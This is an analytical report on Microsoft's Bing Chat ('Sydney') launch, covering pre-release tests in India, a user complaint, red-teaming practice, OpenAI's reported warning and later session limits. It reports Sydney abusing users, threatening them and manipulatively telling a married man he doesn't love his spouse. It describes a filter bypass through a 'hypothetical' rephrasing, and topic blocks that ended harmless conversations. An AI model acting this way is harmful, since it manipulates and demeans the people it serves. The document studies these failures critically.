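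Topic blocks like Zo's would have stopped some of Roose's conversation. A rule against discussing the chatbot's own feelings would have stopped him well before he reached the shadow self, and Microsoft soon added something similar. But blocking words would not have prevented the argument about Avatar, unless Microsoft was willing to block films or dates. A search engine also can't block as many harmless topics as Zo did, since people have good reasons to search for love poems, divorce lawyers and Jungian psychology.

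Bing Chat's filter had the same limits. It deleted Sydney's replies three times while Roose watched, when they described things such as making a deadly virus or stealing nuclear access codes. After the first deletion, he asked again and stressed that the question was hypothetical. Sydney listed hacking, scams and misinformation, and the filter let the list through. It also did not delete any of Sydney's declarations of love. "You're married, but you don't love your spouse" contains no word that a filter could sensibly forbid, and it is objectionable only because a search engine said it to a man who had just protested that he was married.

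Selecting replies from a store, as Xiaoice did, would have been the most effective of the three. If Bing Chat had been limited to polite, impersonal stored sentences, it could hardly have accused anybody of being a bad user. But it also couldn't have summarized current search results for new questions, because nobody can write those summaries in advance. Microsoft might have used stored replies for conversation and generated ones for search. The model would then have had to classify each message, which would have been difficult in the Avatar conversation because it began with a film and turned into a quarrel.

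Xiaoice's selection would not have removed Sydney's affection anyway, because Xiaoice's team wanted an affectionate persona. Sydney wrote "You make me feel happy" to Roose, which would have been a good reply from Xiaoice to one of the men who regarded it as a girlfriend. Microsoft had spent years making Xiaoice say such things, and was embarrassed when Sydney said them unasked. It had some reason to treat the two differently, since Xiaoice's users wanted company and Roose was testing a search engine. But even for a chatbot built for affection, it would be a serious fault to tell a married man that his spouse doesn't love him after he has asked to talk about something else.

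## What Microsoft knew before releasing Bing Chat, and what it changed afterwards

Microsoft began testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020, more than two years before it launched Bing Chat. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's website that the chatbot had been abusive. How badly this reflects on the company depends mainly on which model the user was talking to and who at Microsoft heard about the complaint.

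| Date | Event | Model involved | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2020 | Tests of Sydney in India | "Earlier models", which Microsoft did not name | Microsoft confirmed it |
| June 2022 | Responsible AI Standard | All Microsoft's AI systems | Published document |
| Late summer 2022 | First red-teaming, with OpenAI | GPT-4 without safeguards | Microsoft's own account |
| 2022 | Test of GPT-4 on Bing in India | GPT-4 | Microsoft denied it, then reportedly confirmed it |
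| 23 November 2022 | Complaint that Sydney was abusive | Unknown | The post is real; nobody has authenticated the replies it quotes |
| Before February 2023 | Red-teaming of Bing Chat | GPT-4 combined with Bing search | Microsoft's own account |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's advice to slow down | Early GPT-4 | One newspaper's report, which Microsoft would not discuss |

### Sydney before Bing Chat

Between 2017 and 2021 Microsoft worked on separate chatbots for different websites and services, then moved towards a single one called Sydney, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* (2023). Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft spokesperson, described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models". She said tests in India had helped inform Microsoft's work on the new Bing.

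Other accounts differ slightly on the dates and places. Microsoft told Al-Sibai only that the tests had begun "more than a year ago" (*Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*). Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the November complaint, thought Microsoft had also tested Sydney in Indonesia. A commenter on Marcus's timeline linked to a forum post that seemed to mention a Bing chatbot named Sydney in 2021, which supports the early start.

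People in India were not necessarily using the same technology as Roose, even though both chatbots were called Sydney. Microsoft only started examining GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so Sydney must have run on something else for most of the test. Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at Microsoft, wrote that OpenAI had shown the company a new model that summer, and that this inspired his team to build it into Bing.

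### The rules Microsoft had written for itself

Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for its AI products, on 21 June 2022. Sarah Bird told CTech that the first version, from 2019, was "not very actionable" and that teams struggled to apply it because it required them to make a system fair but contained no instructions for doing so.

The new version was 27 pages long and set specific goals under each of six principles: fairness, transparency, inclusion, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and accountability. Fairness had three goals. A system should work equally well for different groups of people, should not reinforce existing imbalances when it distributes something such as credit, and should not stereotype or demean a group. Bird considered the third goal the most relevant to Bing Chat.

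A team that followed the third goal would look for the kind of thing Tay posted, but not necessarily for a chatbot that insults one user over the date, since that demeans no group. Such behaviour fits more naturally under reliability and safety, where testers have to think of a failure before they can check for it.

Microsoft said it had developed the new Bing in line with the Standard. Reid Blackman, a digital ethics adviser, argued in The New York Times that such hasty development violated the company's commitments, as IT Brew (2023) reported. Having the Standard makes it harder for Microsoft to plead inexperience, but doesn't show whether the Bing team followed it.

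### "You are irrelevant and doomed"

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about an argument with Sydney. The chatbot had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you," and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another reply in which the chatbot called itself perfect and wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

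Gupta grew more aggressive as the argument went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023). Angry customers are common enough that a search engine has to cope with them, though Microsoft could have blamed the episode on provocation.

A support worker who replied to one user's post wasn't sure she understood it and asked whether it was about Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Another user wrote that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely". Marcus found another example from 5 December, which he thought had the same mixture of gaslighting and passive-aggressive emoticons that became familiar in February.

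Mollman could not confirm that Sydney had written the replies, and Microsoft would not comment on the exchange. There is still good reason to believe Gupta, because the post appeared nearly three months before the press described Sydney's manner, so Gupta could not have copied it from the news. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison noted in July 2025 that an archived copy of the thread survives.

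### Whether the testers in India used GPT-4

In February 2023, Microsoft said the Indian tests had used "earlier models", implying that Gupta had been talking to a different model from Bing Chat's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed this in a 2024 New York Times article. He said that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased.

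Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint "deployment safety board", which was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test. According to him, the board learned from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop the wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied all this. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, he said, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it.

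Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn part of that denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026, reports that the company has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. The investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam's account is second-hand, and the date of Microsoft's confirmation is uncertain.

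If Microsoft did confirm it, its 2023 statement left out the most important fact about the tests, and Gupta may well have been arguing with an early GPT-4. But a company can run several models at once, and nobody has published which one answered Gupta. Willison thought the complaint showed all the same misbehaviour as Bing Chat, which is some evidence that the model was GPT-4, although a weaker model can also be rude.

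Kokotajlo's claim about the board could be more serious than Gupta's post, because the board's members were responsible for reviewing new models. If he is right, they knew about strange behaviour before the launch. But he was repeating what others had told him, and no public document confirms or refutes it.

### Hundreds of hours of testing

Microsoft tested Bing Chat for bad behaviour before launch. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), red-teaming began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI staff tried to get harmful replies from GPT-4 with no added safeguards. A team of experts from several fields later ran "numerous rounds" of tests on Bing Chat itself.

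Microsoft wrote that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts had spent hundreds of hours testing the chatbot before its release. They played ordinary users as well as attackers, looking for questions that could produce a harmful answer even when the user meant no harm. Microsoft therefore knew that a chatbot could give harmful answers without being provoked by trolls, a possibility Lee had not mentioned in his apology for Tay.

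Beyond these searches for individual faults, Microsoft tried to measure how often Bing Chat went wrong. It named three problems as examples:

- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into breaking its rules;
- harmful content;
- ungrounded content, meaning statements that the search results and the rest of the conversation do not support.

To test for harmful content, experts wrote templates for conversations that might go badly. A second chatbot played the user, following the templates, and GPT-4 labelled the conversations using guidelines adapted from those for human experts. Staff revised the guidelines until GPT-4 and the human labellers largely agreed. Microsoft described this system in April 2023 and called it "updated", so parts of it may have been added after the launch.

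A method like this finds the failures its designers had in mind. A template for hate speech would not lead the second chatbot to insist politely that the year was 2023, and guidelines on hate speech would not flag a declaration of love. Microsoft wrote that it had learned "during the preview period" that very long conversations could lead to repetitive replies or an unintended tone. This comes close to admitting that its earlier tests had missed or underestimated the problem.

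If Microsoft's figures are right, The Decoder went too far in saying that Bing Chat "didn't seem to have undergone extensive security testing", but hundreds of hours of testing can still miss a failure that takes two hours to develop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers had 500 hours and that one in every hundred two-hour conversations went as badly as Roose's. If they spent all their time on two-hour conversations, they could hold 250 and would have an 8% chance of missing the problem (0.99²⁵⁰). If they spent a tenth of their time that way, they would hold 25 and have a 78% chance of missing it.

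Microsoft has not published how long its testers' conversations were. It could have tested long conversations without relying on people's patience, by having a chatbot play the user in many of them at once.

### "Impossible to discover in the lab"

Mikhail Parakhin, then Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, answered the critics on Twitter on 19 February 2023. He wrote that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some cases in its analysis, as Matsakis reported.

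Scott's more general defence to Roose was that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. Yusuf Mehdi, also at Microsoft, told Axios that month, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," a remark quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft's review of the first week likewise said that it had to build the product "in the open with the community".

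This is partly true, because a million people will try things that a few dozen testers don't think of, and testers who know how a chatbot works may find it hard to behave like someone who doesn't.

But Microsoft had already run the kind of trial that Scott and Mehdi thought necessary, with real users in India, and had failed to notice the resulting complaint.

The support worker's reply suggests why. She did not recognise the name of a chatbot that her company was testing on the public, so she was unlikely to know which team to tell. Microsoft could have fixed this without any advance in AI, by telling its forum staff about the test or having someone on the Bing team search the forum for "Sydney" and "Sidney", as Gupta spelled it.

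Still, no public evidence shows that anyone who chose the launch date had read Gupta's post. Windows Central argued that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Parakhin's two statements, if truthful, fit ignorance better. But a company that runs a public test and doesn't read the complaints is also negligent.

Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but she argued that they should have expected trouble anyway after Tay and a run of similar embarrassments at other companies. Meta, for example, had recently taken down a chatbot trained on scientific papers after it produced, among other things, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. She also criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested Sydney in India, contrary to its own principle of transparency.

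### OpenAI's warning and the race with Google

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training, but Microsoft went ahead. Engadget (*OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*) and several other outlets summarised the report. According to Lokmat Times, OpenAI warned that it might take time to minimise "the inaccurate and strange responses".

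Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling TheWrap that it "doesn’t comment on rumors or speculation", and OpenAI did not immediately respond (*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*). The report is plausible, because too little training is also the best explanation for why Bing Chat behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. But that explanation was already circulating by June, and it may have led people to remember the warning as more precise than it was.

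If the warning was as specific as the Journal reported, it is stronger evidence against Microsoft than Gupta's complaint, because OpenAI had built the model and warned Microsoft before the release about the problem that then occurred. Microsoft might reasonably have discounted the warning a little, since OpenAI had a rival chatbot and some interest in delaying Bing's release. The public summaries do not identify who at Microsoft received it.

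Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to hurry. OpenAI had released ChatGPT sooner than Microsoft's employees expected, and some of them worried that it would "steal the new Bing's thunder". In December Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked why the company had a research division at all when OpenAI's 250 people were outdoing its 1,500, according to a report by The Information that TheWrap cited. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, days before Microsoft's launch. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to give millions of people access to the new Bing within weeks.

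Bing's traffic initially rose 15%, according to Engadget, and people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. Google also rushed, and fared worse. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot, Bard, made a mistake, IT Brew reported.

Competitive pressure better explains the timing of the launch than the project as a whole, which Ribas said began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Some Microsoft employees argued that Bing could benefit from watching how the public used ChatGPT, but Bing Chat launched only ten weeks after ChatGPT, which left little time to act on what they learned. No published document shows that managers cut a test short to meet a deadline, so the case that Microsoft put competition ahead of caution depends mostly on the Journal's report.

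In the Times article that Matsakis cited, Blackman concluded from the affair that expecting companies to make great financial sacrifices that no law requires is "a hopeless strategy at scale."

### Five questions at a time

On 17 February 2023, the day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as an exchange. After the fifth exchange in a session, the program prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the conversation so that the model could not continue from it.

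Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answers within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those long conversations could still have involved a lot of people.

Users objected at once, and Microsoft began to relax the limits four days later. In a post quoted by TipRanks, the company said it had imposed them after "a handful of cases" and that many people wanted longer chats back.

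| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| By early March | 6 to 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 15 | 150 |

Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* reported a new daily limit of 100 turns. Parakhin explained soon afterwards that the session limit had dropped from eight to six by mistake, according to Digital Trends (2023). Mehdi said that steady progress by the engineers had made Microsoft confident enough to raise both limits on 8 March.

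Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that Microsoft raised the session limit to 15 chats, the length at which the company had said the trouble began. Microsoft presumably thought its changes to the model and the instructions had made this safe, but it published no figures that would let outsiders check.

### What a session limit leaves unchanged

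The invented chatbot from the discussion of Sydney's training illustrates the effect of limiting session length. It has a 5% chance of leaving its persona at each reply, and once it leaves, it stays out of character for the rest of the session. In a single session of 50 replies, it would be out of character for about 32 of them on average. Splitting the 50 replies into ten sessions of five would reduce that to about 7, because each session starts from the intended persona. With sessions of 15, the average would rise to about 16 in every 50.

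The limit leaves the 5% unchanged, but it restricts how long a conversation can continue after a slip. That is very useful if the worst replies come late, as they did for Roose. With the limit in place, he could not have reached the 44th message, where Sydney declared its love.

Limiting the length of conversations does much less to prevent failures that come early. Bing Chat threatened von Hagen in reply to a single question, and in the quarrel about the film, it got the date wrong in its first answer (Fortune, 2023). Bing Chat could also still find articles about Sydney on the web after a conversation was cleared.

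Microsoft dealt with some of the remaining problems by blocking topics. When Mollman's article appeared on 24 February, Bing Chat was answering questions about its feelings or about Sydney with some version of "I’m sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". This was more courteous than Zo's "like im better than u bye", but it worked in a similar way and had a similar drawback, since someone who asked an innocent question about how the chatbot worked could have the conversation ended.

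Microsoft had no similar partial fix for Tay. Shorter conversations would not have helped much, because any single tweet could cause a scandal, and the company did not yet understand the fault well enough to be sure of removing it. With Bing Chat, it could blame long sessions and keep the service running for most people, who did not have them.

Microsoft also liked some of what it learned from the long sessions. In its review of the first week, it wrote that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", and called this a great example of a new technology finding a market that the company had not fully envisioned. Some two-hour conversations therefore revealed a possible new use for Bing Chat as well as a fault in it. Microsoft would have recognised the appeal of such conversations from its years of work on Xiaoice.

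### Ethics staff and testers after the launch

In March 2023, a few weeks after the trouble with Sydney, Microsoft shut its Ethics & Society team. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, later said that "a single team or a single discipline" could not meet the company's objectives, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*.

Critics could fairly ask why a company would lose ethics staff just after a failure of this sort, but the closure did not mean that Microsoft had given up on the work. In August of that year, Bird still had 85 people under her on the engineering side of responsible AI. A large group of engineers may even have more influence on a product than a separate ethics team, though working closely with product teams may also make it harder for them to tell those teams to wait.

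In July 2023 Microsoft promised that red-team testers for high-risk systems would be independent of the product teams, a practice it took from the financial services industry (Microsoft, 2023). Testers who answer to a product's manager have an obvious reason not to delay its release. Microsoft did not say whether Bing Chat's testers had been independent. The promise also covers only systems that Microsoft classes as high-risk, and people could disagree about whether a chatbot in a search engine is one.

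A year later, Ray described Microsoft's AI Red Team in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. The team began in 2018 as a group of security experts. It had since begun working with researchers who studied harm to society, and had added a linguist and a neuroscientist, among others. Its members spoke 17 languages between them and worked separately from the people who built the products. They played roles such as a teenager pulling a prank, and also used language models to attack other language models automatically.

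The team passes any problem it finds to a second group, which measures how serious it is, and others then fix it. Gupta's complaint in 2022 had no such route to the people who could have acted on it. But the process Ray describes is for problems found by Microsoft's own testers, and her article does not explain how a complaint from the public would enter it.

Microsoft also learned from Bing Chat that long conversations are a risk in themselves, and it was passing this on to other developers within six months of the launch. Its published advice on red-teaming lists limits on "conversational drift" among the standard defences, together with filters and system prompts.

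Microsoft says it has agreed with OpenAI on capability thresholds that trigger a review of the most powerful models before their first release. Such a review might have delayed GPT-4's first appearance on Bing, but only if Microsoft had submitted the model for review. The New Yorker's investigation found that Microsoft had not done so for the test in India.
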